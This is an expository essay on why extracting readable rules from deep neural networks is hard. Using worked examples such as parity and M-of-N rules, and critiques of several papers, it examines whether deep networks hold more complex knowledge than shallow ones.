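# Why rule extraction from deep neural networks is hard, and whether deep networks hold more complex knowledge than shallow ones

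## Rules, hidden layers and the question Bologna and Hayashi asked

Rule extraction is the translation of a trained neural network into rules that people can read, usually of the form "IF these conditions hold, THEN this is the answer". A neural network stores what it learns from examples as a large collection of numbers. Nobody can tell from these numbers alone why the network classed one patient as sick and another as healthy. Researchers have tried to extract rules since the late 1980s, mostly from small networks. Deep networks, which pass their inputs through many layers, have proved much harder to translate. Bologna and Hayashi (2017), in *Characterization of Symbolic Rules Embedded in Deep DIMLP Networks*, attributed this to the complexity of what the inner layers encode, and left open whether deep networks hold more complex knowledge than shallow ones.

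Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives practical reasons for extracting rules from a network. Users of a medical diagnosis system want to know how it reaches its decisions before they trust it, and scientists can use a readable model to find a regularity in their data that they had missed. Craven argues that training a network and then extracting rules can be worthwhile, even though rules can be learned directly from the data, because on some problems networks predict new cases better than rule-learning programs do.

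### Units, weights and layers

These networks are feed-forward, meaning that their simple processing units are arranged in layers, with connections running from each layer to the next. Every unit holds a single number, its activation, typically between 0 and 1. The input layer's activations describe the case (a blood pressure, the brightness of a pixel), and the output layer's activations give the answer. Any layer in between is a hidden layer.

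A unit works out its activation in two steps. First it multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, a number that belongs to that particular connection, and adds up the products together with a constant of its own, the bias:

net input = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + wn·an + bias

Then it puts the sum through an activation function. The simplest is a threshold, which makes the unit's activation 1 if the sum is above 0 and 0 otherwise. Networks that learn usually need a smooth version of the threshold, such as the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−net input)), because the standard training method calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error on the training examples. It then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error.

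Without hidden units, a network can only separate cases with a straight line, or its equivalent in higher dimensions, so it cannot compute even XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Hidden units get around this limit by turning the inputs into new features that the output unit can use to separate the cases with a line. In a network with several hidden layers, the later layers build new features from those computed by earlier ones. Definitions of a deep network vary, but Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, defines a shallow network as one with one or two hidden layers and a deep network as one with more.

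### One unit, three rules

Craven gives an example small enough to do by hand. A threshold unit has five inputs, x1 to x5, each either 1 (true) or 0 (false). The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9. So the unit switches on when

6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 + 0·x4 − 4·x5 − 9 > 0

Start with x1. If it is off, the sum can reach 4 + 4 − 9 = −1 at best, so the unit needs x1. With x1 on and everything else off, the sum stands at −3. Adding x2 brings it to 1, which is enough, unless x5 is also on and takes 4 away again. The same goes for x3. If x2 and x3 are both on, the sum is 5, and x5 can only pull it down to 1, so x5 no longer matters. The input x4 never matters, since its weight is 0. That leaves three rules:

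- IF x1 AND x2 AND NOT x5, THEN the unit is on.
- IF x1 AND x3 AND NOT x5, THEN the unit is on.
- IF x1 AND x2 AND x3, THEN the unit is on.

Each test in a rule is a condition, also called an antecedent, literal or term. The three rules together form a rule set, which is flat because it goes directly from inputs to answer as an OR of ANDs (disjunctive normal form). It matches the unit on all 32 possible inputs, and every part of it is needed. For example, without "NOT x5", the first rule would wrongly cover the case where only x1, x2 and x5 are on, for which the sum is −3.

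A different rule language makes the description shorter. An M-of-N rule fires when at least M of its N conditions hold, and it can describe the unit in a single line: the unit is on IF x1 AND at least 2 of x2, x3, NOT x5. Anyone who measures the complexity of a network's knowledge by counting its rules has to account for the fact that the same unit can need more or fewer rules depending on the rule language. Where inputs are continuous, conditions compare an input with a cut-off, as in "x3 is above 0.5", so the count also depends on where the cut-offs are placed.

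### What a good translation has to do

Few networks are small enough for an exact translation into rules to be readable. Craven therefore defines the task as producing, from a trained network and its training data, a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". How closely the rules match the network is called fidelity, measured as the share of cases on which both give the same answer, while rule accuracy is the share on which the rules give the correct answer.

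Rules can have high fidelity to a network without matching its accuracy. Suppose a network that sorts cases into two classes is right 90% of the time, and the extracted rules agree with it on 95% of cases. If all the disagreements fall on cases that the network got wrong, the rules are right 95% of the time. If they all fall on cases that the network got right, the rules are right only 85% of the time. Wherever the network errs, the person building the rules must choose between copying the error and correcting it. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this the fidelity–accuracy dilemma and proposed separating two kinds of rule extraction. People who extract rules *using* a network want good rules about the world, so fidelity doesn't matter to them. When the rules are extracted *for* a network, the goal is to learn what the network does, including its mistakes, and the rules should not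 be judged by accuracy. Studying the knowledge inside deep networks requires the second kind, so a rule set with excellent accuracy but mediocre fidelity is poor evidence about that knowledge.

Comprehensibility is the third aim, and the hardest to measure. The usual proxies are the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Bologna and Hayashi note that keeping a rule set small can reduce both accuracy and coverage. Accuracy can fall because more rules can usually capture more of the cases. Coverage falls if, for example, a doctor who only wants to know why patients are sick discards every rule that concludes "healthy". The list becomes much shorter, but it no longer explains why anyone is healthy. Bologna and Hayashi also cite Freitas, who argued that a small number of rules does not guarantee easy reading and proposed a measure that depends mostly on the average number of conditions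 per rule.

The size of a rule set also depends on whether the rules are ordered. In an ordered set (IF … ELSE IF … ELSE), each rule applies only when all the earlier ones have failed, so the tenth rule implicitly includes the negation of the first nine. An unordered set states every condition explicitly, so it is generally longer, but a reader can judge each rule without the others. Comparing two networks by rule count means little if one set is ordered and the other is not.

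### Looking inside the network, or only at its answers

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the classification that the field still uses. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) lists its five dimensions as the form of the rules, how much of the network's internal structure the method uses, how well the method carries over to other kinds of network and training, the quality of the rules, and how much computation the method needs. Most later reviews kept mainly the second dimension, which is the most relevant to depth.

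Decompositional extraction describes the hidden and output units one by one and then combines the descriptions. Craven illustrates it with a network of five inputs and three hidden units. The first hidden unit is on when x1 and x2 are on, the second when x2, x3 and x4 are, and the third when x5 is. The output unit is on when at least one hidden unit is. These statements form a layered rule set, in which some rules have conditions that refer to intermediate concepts (the hidden units) defined by other rules. Substituting the definitions gives a flat set of three rules, "IF x1 AND x2", "IF x2 AND x3 AND x4" and "IF x5". In this case the substitution doesn't make the rule set any larger. The procedure assumes that one can treat each hidden unit as on or off, but a unit with a smooth activation function may well have an activation of 0.4.

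Black-box extraction, called "pedagogical" in the literature, ignores the hidden units. It feeds inputs to the network, records the outputs and learns rules from the pairs. Craven's program, Trepan, does this by querying the network as often as necessary and fitting a decision tree, a branching sequence of tests in which each path from top to bottom is a rule. Mixed methods, called "eclectic", make some use of the network's internals but still produce rules that run directly from inputs to outputs.

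Only the decompositional approach has to deal with each hidden layer in turn, so an explanation that blames hidden layers applies most directly there.

### Where the question came from

Before the middle of the 2010s there was hardly any evidence about deep networks. When Zilke introduced a decompositional method called DeepRED in a 2015 thesis, Zilke knew of no earlier algorithm that anyone had explicitly tested on a deep network, and found that most authors had used only one hidden layer. A table in Hailesilassie's review a year later lists fourteen methods. Thirteen are for standard shallow networks (one of them also for recurrent networks), and only DeepRED is for deep networks.

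Directly after the table, Hailesilassie writes, "The challenge of DNN is the complexity of its hidden layers." (DNN stands for deep neural network.) The review supports this claim with no experiment, measure of complexity or citation. The table doesn't support it either. Hailesilassie remarks that many of the methods were developed without considering deep networks, but this is little evidence that the methods would have failed on them. The one method that had been tried on deep networks was highly accurate on several datasets, according to the review. Hailesilassie does say that an older method, CRED, cannot be applied directly to deep networks, but its extension, DeepRED, can. Hailesilassie also asserts, without a test, that the number of hidden layers does not affect black-box methods.

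Bologna and Hayashi cited the review and adopted its diagnosis with a slight change, describing the main difficulty as "the complexity of knowledge representation in the hidden layers". A stack of layers can be complex simply because it has many parts, but their stronger claim is about what those parts encode. They called it an open question whether the knowledge embedded in deep networks is "more complex or not than that related to shallow architectures", and suggested that rules extracted from deep networks could help show how depth improves accuracy.

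Bologna and Hayashi come closest to proposing a mechanism in a passage on feature detectors, the input patterns to which particular hidden units respond. If all inputs were 0 or 1 and all weights had the same magnitude, the signs of a hidden unit's weights would show which pattern it responds to most strongly. In real networks, inputs and weights are continuous, and many different inputs produce the same activation. With many hidden layers, they write, characterizing features "becomes intractable". They don't prove or measure this, and the point about continuous inputs and weights also applies to a network with one hidden layer. Their own experiments used networks designed to make rules easier to extract. On one digit-recognition task, deep networks and ensembles of shallow ones gave rule sets of similar complexity, which hardly suggests that depth makes knowledge more complex.

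Later surveys show only modest progress. El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers covering 81 distinct methods and concluded that most were for networks with no more than three hidden layers. They took that figure from an earlier review, and it counts three layers as shallow. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), which proposes a competing method, states that recent decompositional methods "typically scale only to very small networks". *Bern2Edge* (2026) still names just two decompositional methods for deep networks, DeepRED and the more scalable ECLAIRE. The practical difficulty therefore seems real, but its cause is less clear. *NEUROLOGIC* traces it to the number of input attributes, with which the search for rules grows exponentially, and a shallow network can also have many inputs.

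### Three questions in place of one

Bologna and Hayashi's remarks combine three questions that can have different answers. One is why extraction is hard, and how much of the difficulty comes from depth. In 1996, when one hidden layer was the norm, Craven wrote that networks have too many parameters to understand, that their inputs interact nonlinearly, and that several hidden units often jointly represent a feature, so no single unit corresponds to anything recognizable. Depth contributes to a difficulty only if the difficulty grows as layers are added while the numbers of inputs and units stay roughly the same.

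Whether deep networks hold more complex knowledge is a separate question, because a network can be hard to translate into rules even when it computes something simple. It might take a roundabout route to an answer that one short rule would give. We can't tell from failed extraction alone whether a network is like this or its answers really need thousands of rules.

Another suggestion is that rules could explain the accuracy gained from depth, which would require more of the rules than either of the other questions does. Suppose a deep network is right on 97% of cases and a shallow one on 95%, and the rules extracted from the deep network have a fidelity of 95%. The deep network's advantage is two percentage points, but the rules disagree with it on 5% of cases, so the cases that account for its advantage could all be among those the rules fail to reproduce.

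## What it can mean for a network's knowledge to be complex

Bologna and Hayashi ask whether deep networks hold more complex knowledge than shallow ones. "Knowledge" here could mean what a network computes or how it computes it. Function complexity is the complexity of the mapping from inputs to answers, regardless of how a network computes it. Representation complexity is the complexity of the internal steps a particular network takes. Networks with the same function complexity can differ in representation complexity, because very different networks can compute the same function.

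Parity is true when an odd number of its binary inputs are 1. A shallow network of threshold units can compute it for eight inputs with only one hidden layer of eight units. Unit 1 is on when at least one input is 1, unit 2 when at least two inputs are, and so on up to unit 8. The output unit weights these activations +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. If five inputs are 1, the first five hidden units are on and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Every odd count gives 1 and every even count gives 0, so with a bias of −0.5 the output unit is on only when the count is odd.

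A deep network can do the same job in pairs. It computes XOR on inputs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, then on the four results in pairs, and finally on the remaining two. Each XOR takes three units: one that is on for "a but not b", one for "b but not a", and one that is on when either of the others is. In *DeepRED* (2016), Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen built a parity network by hand with hidden layers of 8, 4, 4, 2 and 2 units, which fits this arrangement.

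The two networks agree on all 256 inputs, so their function complexity is identical on any measure. In particular, they have the same smallest flat rule set, because whether a flat rule set is correct depends only on the inputs and answers. Their internal structures have little in common, and it isn't obvious which is more complex. The deep network has more units (21 versus 9, counting the output unit), but the shallow one has more connections (72 versus 42).

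This creates a problem for the original question, because Bologna and Hayashi blamed the representation in the hidden layers but described the complexity of rule sets by the number of rules and of conditions per rule, and all their conditions compare an input variable with a number. If such rule sets were perfectly faithful and as small as possible, they would differ only when the networks' functions differed. Real extracted rule sets are neither, so a method that works through the hidden layers might well produce a longer list for one parity network than for the other. The list alone would not show whether the extra length came from a convoluted network or a poor search for rules. Rule counts are still useful for comparing functions, because two networks trained on the same data rarely compute exactly the same function.

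### What each measure tracks

| Measure | What it describes | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | A given rule set | How many separate combinations of conditions lead to the answer |
| Conditions per rule | A given rule set | How specific each combination is |
| Size of the smallest flat rule set | The function | How far cases with the same answer fall into groups that a few input conditions can pick out |
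| Size of the smallest layered rule set or circuit | The function | How compactly one can compute the answer when intermediate results are allowed |
| Size of a layered rule set read off a network | That network | The steps the network actually takes |
| Kolmogorov complexity (length of the shortest program that produces an object) | The function, or the network itself | How much information the object contains, in whatever form |

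A circuit here is a layered rule set drawn as a diagram, with a gate for each intermediate concept. The size of the smallest circuit that computes a function still depends only on the function, so it is the same for both parity networks. Learning how a network represents the function requires describing its actual hidden units. Researchers also count linear regions (the pieces of input space on which a network computes a single linear formula) and measure interaction order (how many inputs have a joint effect).

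### Parity on eight bits

A correct flat rule for parity must mention all eight inputs. If it left out x8, for example, it would fire on two cases that differ only in x8. One of them has an odd number of 1s and the other an even number, so the rule would be wrong on one. Each correct rule therefore covers exactly one case. Half of the 256 cases are odd, so the smallest flat rule set has 128 rules of 8 conditions each, or 1,024 conditions in all, followed by "otherwise false".

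With intermediate concepts, the description is much shorter. The XOR of x1 and x2 takes two rules:

- IF x1 AND NOT x2, THEN a.
- IF x2 AND NOT x1, THEN a.

Again, a is otherwise false. That makes four conditions per XOR, and the tree has seven XORs, so the layered set has 14 rules and 28 conditions. The gap widens quickly as inputs are added:

| Inputs | Flat rules | Flat conditions | Layered conditions |
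|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 12 |
| 8 | 128 | 1,024 | 28 |
| 16 | 32,768 | 524,288 | 60 |

No function of eight bits needs more flat rules than parity, which needs 128. The 256 possible cases form 128 pairs that differ only in x8. A pair needs one rule that ignores x8 if both cases are true, one rule with all eight conditions if only one is true, and no rule if neither is true, so 128 rules are always enough. By flat rule count, parity is as complex as a function of eight bits can be, even though most people could learn it from one sentence.

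### The same knowledge in different rule languages

The count of 1,024 conditions assumes that each condition tests a single input. If a condition can instead be an M-of-N test, four rules are enough for parity: the answer is true if at least 1 but not 2 of the inputs are 1, or at least 3 but not 4, or at least 5 but not 6, or at least 7 but not 8. The shallow network's hidden units compute these same eight tests.

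The length of a description extracted from a trained network can depend on the form of rule used. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) trained a network on small pictures of clothing and described one unit in its first hidden layer by a rule that fires when at least 5 of 13 conditions hold. This rule takes one line, but rules that can only list conditions that must all hold would need a separate rule for every way of choosing 5 conditions out of 13, which makes 1,287 rules and 6,435 conditions.

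The rules cannot be merged. There are 1,287 situations in which exactly five of the conditions hold. A rule that covered two of these situations could require only the conditions that hold in both, and there are at most four of those. It would then wrongly fire when only those shared conditions hold.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez measure complexity using the long, flat form of a rule, then normalize the result. Before normalization, an M-of-N rule's complexity is M times the number of ways to choose M conditions out of N. They present this as an analogue of Kolmogorov complexity, which is also based on a minimal description. But the flat form is minimal only among flat rule sets, and the one-line rule they started with is a far shorter description of the same unit.

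Whether an exact rule set exists can depend on the language the rules are written in. Zilke and colleagues made an artificial data set whose true rules include comparisons between continuous inputs, such as "x3 is above x4", because decision trees have trouble with them. In a language with such comparisons, this takes one condition. If each condition can only compare an input with a fixed number, the rules have to approximate the line x3 = x4 with a staircase. When both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an evenly spaced staircase of 9 rules gets 5% of cases wrong, and one of 49 rules gets 1% wrong. No finite number of these rules gets every case right. For functions like this, a rule count is meaningful only alongside the fidelity the rules reach.

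### How much information the rules contain

Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to measure complexity independently of the choice of language. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the rules, rather than the number of rules. A program for the flat parity rules could go through all combinations of eight 0s and 1s and write a rule for each one with an odd number of 1s, using that combination as the rule's conditions. A program for the layered rules could pair up the inputs, write two XOR rules for each pair, and repeat this with the results until only one is left. Either program takes a few lines of code. The flat list is about 37 times as long as the layered one, but it contains no more information. With 16 inputs instead of 8, the flat list grows to half a million conditions, but only one number changes in the program that prints it.

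With 20 inputs there are 1,048,576 possible cases. If a coin toss decides a function's answer to each, then almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits can reproduce the answers, because there are far fewer short programs than possible functions. Yet this random function needs fewer flat rules than parity. Pairing up the cases as before gives 524,288 pairs, and parity needs a rule for each. In the random function, neither case is true in about a quarter of the pairs, so roughly 393,000 rules are enough. Parity is therefore more complex than the random function when measured by the number of flat rules, but far simpler when measured by the length of the shortest program.

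No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and its value depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This hardly matters for large objects, but a function of eight bits has only 256 answers to store, so the fixed number can dominate the measurement.

In practice, one can only find upper limits, for example by compressing a file. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists file size in bytes as a generally applicable measure in its catalogue of measures for explanations, assuming that sparse explanations compress more easily. But a standard compression program can miss a regularity that a purpose-built program of a few lines would exploit.

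### Size and comprehension

So far, these measures have little to do with a human reader. Bologna and Hayashi cite Freitas's objection to counting rules. Freitas called his alternative measure prediction-explanation size. It emphasizes the length of individual rules, which makes sense for someone who wants to know why a network gave a certain answer in one case. If the rules are unordered, that person only needs to read a rule that applies to the case.

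Parity shows how much this changes the comparison. In the flat set of 1,024 conditions, the explanation for any odd case is a single rule with 8 conditions. In the layered set of 28, a reader must follow the case through all seven XORs, with two conditions at each, so the explanation has at least 14 conditions. The flat set is worse for even cases, because no rule fires and the reader must either check all 128 rules or trust the default. Adding 128 rules for the even cases would fix this, making the set more useful to this reader but twice as large.

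Some experimental evidence suggests that people take longer to use larger rule sets. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave online participants small rule sets about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that prior knowledge couldn't help. Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check a recommendation, or judge whether changing one input would affect the recommendation's correctness. Each extra line in the rule set added about 1 second to the response time, and each extra term in a rule's conclusion added about 2 seconds, although the effect of size was statistically clear in only one of the two settings. Accuracy didn't measurably fall, perhaps because the instructions told participants to put accuracy before speed.

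Intermediate concepts had a larger effect. Participants took about 6 seconds longer for each additional one. They also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had a name and a separate definition than when it was written out in full each time. The researchers had not expected this. A layered rule set is therefore not necessarily easier to read than a flat one, even if it is shorter.

These results don't show that flat rules are always easier. The largest of these rule sets had ten lines or five intermediate concepts, so writing a concept out in full added little length, whereas for parity it turns 28 conditions into 1,024. The analysis also excluded more than half of the recruits, mostly because they failed the practice questions. Experts might read rules differently. Lage and colleagues call for further tests with concepts that are more familiar or that the rules use more often. They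 also cite earlier work by Schmid and colleagues, in which recognizable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster.

Size is still a useful measure. Anyone can check it, and Lage and colleagues point to Feldman's finding that how hard a concept is to learn correlates with the length of its logical description. Suzuki and Wang (2026) argue in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that an interpretable explanation must be short, because people can read and remember only so much, but that shortness alone is not enough. That seems right, provided that the explanation can use any language the reader understands. The 1,024 conditions for parity are unreadable as a list, but a reader who spots the pattern can replace them with "an odd number of 1s". A long rule set therefore proves that a function is hard to understand only if no shorter description exists.

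### Must a short explanation be wrong somewhere?

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses Kolmogorov complexity to argue that simple explanations of complex models must contain errors. The central theorem is that if an explanation's shortest program is shorter than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the explanation and the model differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the explanation's short program would also compute the model. This contradicts the assumption that the model has no program that short.

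The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition and has little to do with depth. Rao defines an AI system as a function and deliberately leaves out how the system is built, so a deep and a shallow network that compute the same function have the same complexity. A large network can also compute a simple function, and Rao shows that such a function has a perfect explanation that is equally simple. For parity, that explanation is a few words long no matter how many layers the network has.

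The theorem also doesn't limit fidelity by much, since a single disagreement between the explanation and the network satisfies it. Suppose a network with 20 binary inputs computes parity except on 1,000 randomly chosen input combinations, where it gives the opposite answer. Describing the exceptions takes about 11,500 bits, so the network's function is far more complex than parity, but the explanation "an odd number of 1s" still has a fidelity of 99.9%. Rao's general bound on the size of the error concerns the worst case, and for a network that answers yes or no, one mistake already makes the worst-case error as large as it can be.

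Rao makes a stronger claim about random functions of n bits. The table for such a function contains 2^n answers, and according to the theorem, any explanation shorter than the table by about n bits is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right, because an explanation could store three quarters of the table and answer "false" everywhere else. It would be well under the length limit and wrong on only about half of the remaining quarter, or one eighth of all inputs. The proof adds up a small probability of success over all possible short explanations, but there are too many of them for the total to stay small. The same calculation does work for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table, so random functions do resist short explanations, but the threshold is much lower than Rao's.

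Another theorem is meant to extend the argument to practical measures, such as the number of weights in a network. It gives a minimum error for an explanation, which rises with the size of the network and falls with the size of the explanation. To derive it, Rao treats the length of a network's description as roughly equal to its Kolmogorov complexity, but the earlier result he relies on shows only that the length is an upper limit on that complexity. Adding thousands of redundant units to a parity network makes it larger without changing its function, so the short explanation remains perfect. The size of a deep network is therefore not evidence that its function is complex.

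Rao's analysis identifies the number of inputs as a source of long explanations. For functions whose output changes only gradually, Rao divides the range of each input into steps and stores one value for each resulting box. Ten steps per input give 100 boxes for two inputs and 100 million for eight. The number of layers doesn't enter the calculation. An explanation of this type may have to be this long, though many functions have much shorter ones.

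Suzuki and Wang prove a limit that takes performance into account and allows any form of explanation, including those that use subroutines, which they note that work on decision trees and lists doesn't necessarily consider. Up to small terms, their inequality is:

prediction error + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ average complexity of the correct output, given the input

Prediction error here is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a system predicts its outputs. The right-hand side is the length of the shortest program that turns an input into the correct output, averaged over cases. This average can be large when the output is a page of text or an image. When the output is a yes or a no, a program can contain the answer, so the right-hand side never exceeds a small constant. The inequality therefore can't be used to determine how short a faithful rule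 set can be for the two-class networks on which Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED.

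## Why single hidden units are hard to describe by rules

Limits on the length of an explanation concern the function a network computes. Decompositional extraction faces a further obstacle, because it has to describe the hidden units as well, and many researchers doubt that hidden units have short descriptions. Their reason is that networks use distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. The argument against rules then goes as follows:

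- A concept that people would recognize, such as a sleeve in a picture of a shirt, corresponds to a pattern over many hidden units, and no single unit stands for it.
- A single unit therefore responds to a mixture of circumstances that have little in common.
- A rule for when the unit is on must either list all these circumstances, which makes it long, or leave some out, which makes it wrong.

If all of this holds, a method that combines descriptions of single units is working with bad material from the start.

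Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, argue that we can understand what activates a unit in the first hidden layer and what effect a unit has in the last. For units in the layers between, it is much harder to relate either the causes or the effects to anything meaningful, such as the network's inputs and outputs. A unit's effect also depends on all the other units in its layer, because the next layer responds to their combination. In addition, deep networks can make reliable decisions by adding up a very large number of weak regularities, and nothing in the network distinguishes the real ones from accidents of the training data. Frosst and Hinton conclude that it "seems wise to abandon the idea" of explaining decisions through individual hidden units, and they train a decision tree to imitate the network's answers instead.

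Only the point about in-between layers depends on depth. A network needs at least three hidden layers to have one between the first and the last, so shallower networks don't have this problem. The other two points apply to any network with enough units in a layer. Frosst and Hinton's experiments test their decision tree but don't test any of these claims.

A single unit shows why weak regularities are a problem for rules. Suppose a threshold unit has three binary inputs with a weight of 1, a hundred more with a weight of 0.1, and a bias of −6.5, and that each input is independently on half the time. The weak inputs contribute 5 on average, so the unit turns on roughly when at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs are on. But this rule is wrong in about 12% of cases, because the weak inputs' total varies enough to change the output. Each weak input has little effect, so adding a few of them to the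 rule hardly helps.

The argument has gaps, however. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that some units do correspond to clean concepts, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1, though these units seem to be rare in large language models. The last step is also doubtful, because a unit can respond to a mixture that has no name and still have a short rule. Craven's five-input unit has the one-line rule "x1 AND at least 2 of x2, x3, NOT x5", whether or not that combination matches a familiar concept. Researchers therefore need to measure how long the rules for hidden units have to be.

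### Measuring the rules a unit needs

Odense and d'Avila Garcez tried to measure how hard it is to describe a single hidden unit by rules. They describe the unit by an M-of-N rule whose conditions refer to the units directly below it. When they test the rule, they use the network's real activations in the layer below, so errors in one layer's rules don't carry over to the next.

Activations are continuous, so the method first chooses a cut-off above which a unit counts as on. It picks the cut-off with the highest information gain, meaning the one that most reduces uncertainty about the network's answer. Suppose a unit has activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on three patients whom the network classes as healthy, and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 on three whom it classes as sick. A cut-off of 0.5 removes all uncertainty, a gain of 1 bit, whereas a cut-off of 0.15 gains only 0.19 bits. The method then chooses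 a cut-off for each of the unit's inputs in the same way, but picks the one that most reduces uncertainty about whether the unit is on.

These gains are also evidence about distributed representation. In the convolutional layers of an image network, groups of units share weights and respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. Odense and d'Avila Garcez describe only the most informative unit of each group. In one group in the first layer of their clothing network, the best unit had a gain of 0.015, which is less than 1% of the information needed to identify one of ten classes, so knowing whether that unit is on barely helps to predict the network's answer.

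Next, the method ranks the inputs by the absolute value of their weights and negates the condition for any input with a negative weight. It only considers rules that use the first N inputs in this ranking. For a unit with 25 inputs, this leaves 325 rules plus "always on" and "always off", compared with about 420 million if any set of inputs were allowed. The thesis *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019) proves that the ranking leads to the most accurate M-of-N rule when the inputs are binary and all their combinations count equally. The ranking can miss the best rule when inputs are correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are. If two inputs with large weights nearly always agree, the second adds little to the rule, and a lower-ranked input might have been more useful.

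The method then scores every remaining rule R by a loss and keeps the one with the lowest:

L(R) = E(R) + β·C(R)

E is the share of test cases on which the rule and the unit disagree, C is the rule's complexity, and β sets the price of complexity. For a rule that requires M of N conditions, on a unit with n inputs,

C(R) = log(M × ways to choose M from N) / log(m × ways to choose m from n), where m is (n + 1)/2, rounded up.

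The numerator is the logarithm of the number of conditions in the rule's flat form. The denominator is the same logarithm for the longest M-of-N rule that uses all n inputs, so complexity ranges from 0 for a single condition to 1 for the longest rule.

For the clothing unit that needed a 5-of-13 rule, the search found three rules at different values of β. The unit has 25 inputs, a square of five by five pixels, so one can work out the complexities from the formula:

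| Rule | Flat conditions | Complexity | Disagreement with the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 13 | 6,435 | 0.49 | 2.5% |
| 3 of 4 | 12 | 0.14 | 4.3% |
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 13% |

With these values, the 5-of-13 rule has the lowest loss of the three when β is below about 0.05, the 3-of-4 rule when β is between about 0.05 and 0.6, and the single condition when β is above about 0.6. Replacing the 5-of-13 rule with the 3-of-4 rule raises disagreement by 1.8 percentage points but cuts the number of flat conditions from thousands to twelve.

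The paper prints the three disagreements as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but these appear to be fractions with a percent sign added by mistake. In his thesis, Odense reports an error of 0.061 for a similar unit and gives this as 93.9% accuracy. The same slip affects the paper's most striking result, an average error of "0.013%" for rules describing the output layer of a digit-recognition network. That would mean 99.987% accuracy, but the paper's table lists at most 99.6% for this layer. It lists 98.7% for simple rules, which matches an error of 0.013, a hundred times the printed figure.

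### How close the search comes to the best rules

A poor rule might reflect a poor search, so Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their method with CORELS, a program that learns ordered lists of rules and guarantees that no better list exists within limits set by the user. For the first hidden layer of a small network trained to rate used cars, CORELS reached 93.4% accuracy at a complexity of 0.124, while their method reached 90.3% at 0.131. For the second layer, the figures were 99.05% at 0.053 and 98.4% at 0.057. (Accuracy here means agreement with the unit, which makes it a kind of fidelity.)

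They call their M-of-N rules "only marginally worse" than those from CORELS. That is fair in percentage points, but the M-of-N rules make nearly 50% more errors in the first layer and about two thirds more in the second. CORELS ran out of memory on a network that classifies DNA sequences, and nobody could run it on the larger image networks. If the M-of-N search falls further behind on larger networks, some of the apparent difficulty of describing their units by rules may come from the search itself.

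### Difficulty by layer

The small networks allow a comparison of shallow networks, which have one hidden layer, with a network that has two. The car network has hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. The other two networks have one hidden layer each, with 100 units for locating proteins in *E. coli* bacteria and 25 for the DNA task. The figures for hidden layers come from the paper, and those for output layers come from Odense's thesis. The two sources use different values of β, so small differences between their figures mean little.

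| Network | Layer described | Accuracy of rules | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | First hidden | 90.3% | 0.131 |
| Cars | Second hidden | 98.4% | 0.057 |
| Cars | Output | 99.7% | 0.0 |
| *E. coli* | Only hidden | 89.4% | 0.132 |
| *E. coli* | Output | 96.5% | 0.06 |
| DNA | Only hidden | 89% | 0.239 |
| DNA | Output | 96.4% | 0.06 |

In the car network, the second hidden layer is much easier to describe than the first. Its units have 16 inputs, so their complexity of 0.057 corresponds to about two flat conditions per rule. In the two networks with a single hidden layer, the hidden units are at least about as hard to describe as those in the car network's first layer. Hidden units can therefore be hard to describe with short rules even in a network with one hidden layer, and later layers are not always harder than earlier ones.

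The evidence on deep networks comes from three networks trained to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each has two convolutional layers, a dense layer of 128 units (each of which receives input from the whole preceding layer) and a softmax layer, which outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. The first network uses the activation function ReLU, which keeps positive net inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The second uses tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. The third also uses ReLU, but Odense and d'Avila Garcez first trained its hidden layers as an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and then trained the softmax layer.

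In the ReLU and tanh networks, the dense third layer is the hardest to describe and the softmax layer is by far the easiest. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that the dense layer is hard because its units have many inputs that matter little individually but a great deal together, as in the example with a hundred weak weights. The number of inputs can't fully explain the difficulty, because a softmax unit has 128 inputs and is still easier to describe than a first-layer unit, which has only 9. The third layer is also the only hidden layer with a linear activation, so its units pass on their net input unchanged and have no natural point at which they switch on. Because the layers differ in so many ways, the result can't be attributed to the third layer's position.

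All three networks are equally deep, but how easily rules can describe their units also depends on the activation function and the training. The lowest achievable error is about the same for the ReLU and tanh networks, but rules for the first three layers of the tanh network can be made much simpler before they lose accuracy. In the autoencoder, the third layer is easier to describe than in either of the other networks, but the softmax layer is the one for which the search found no accurate rules at any complexity.

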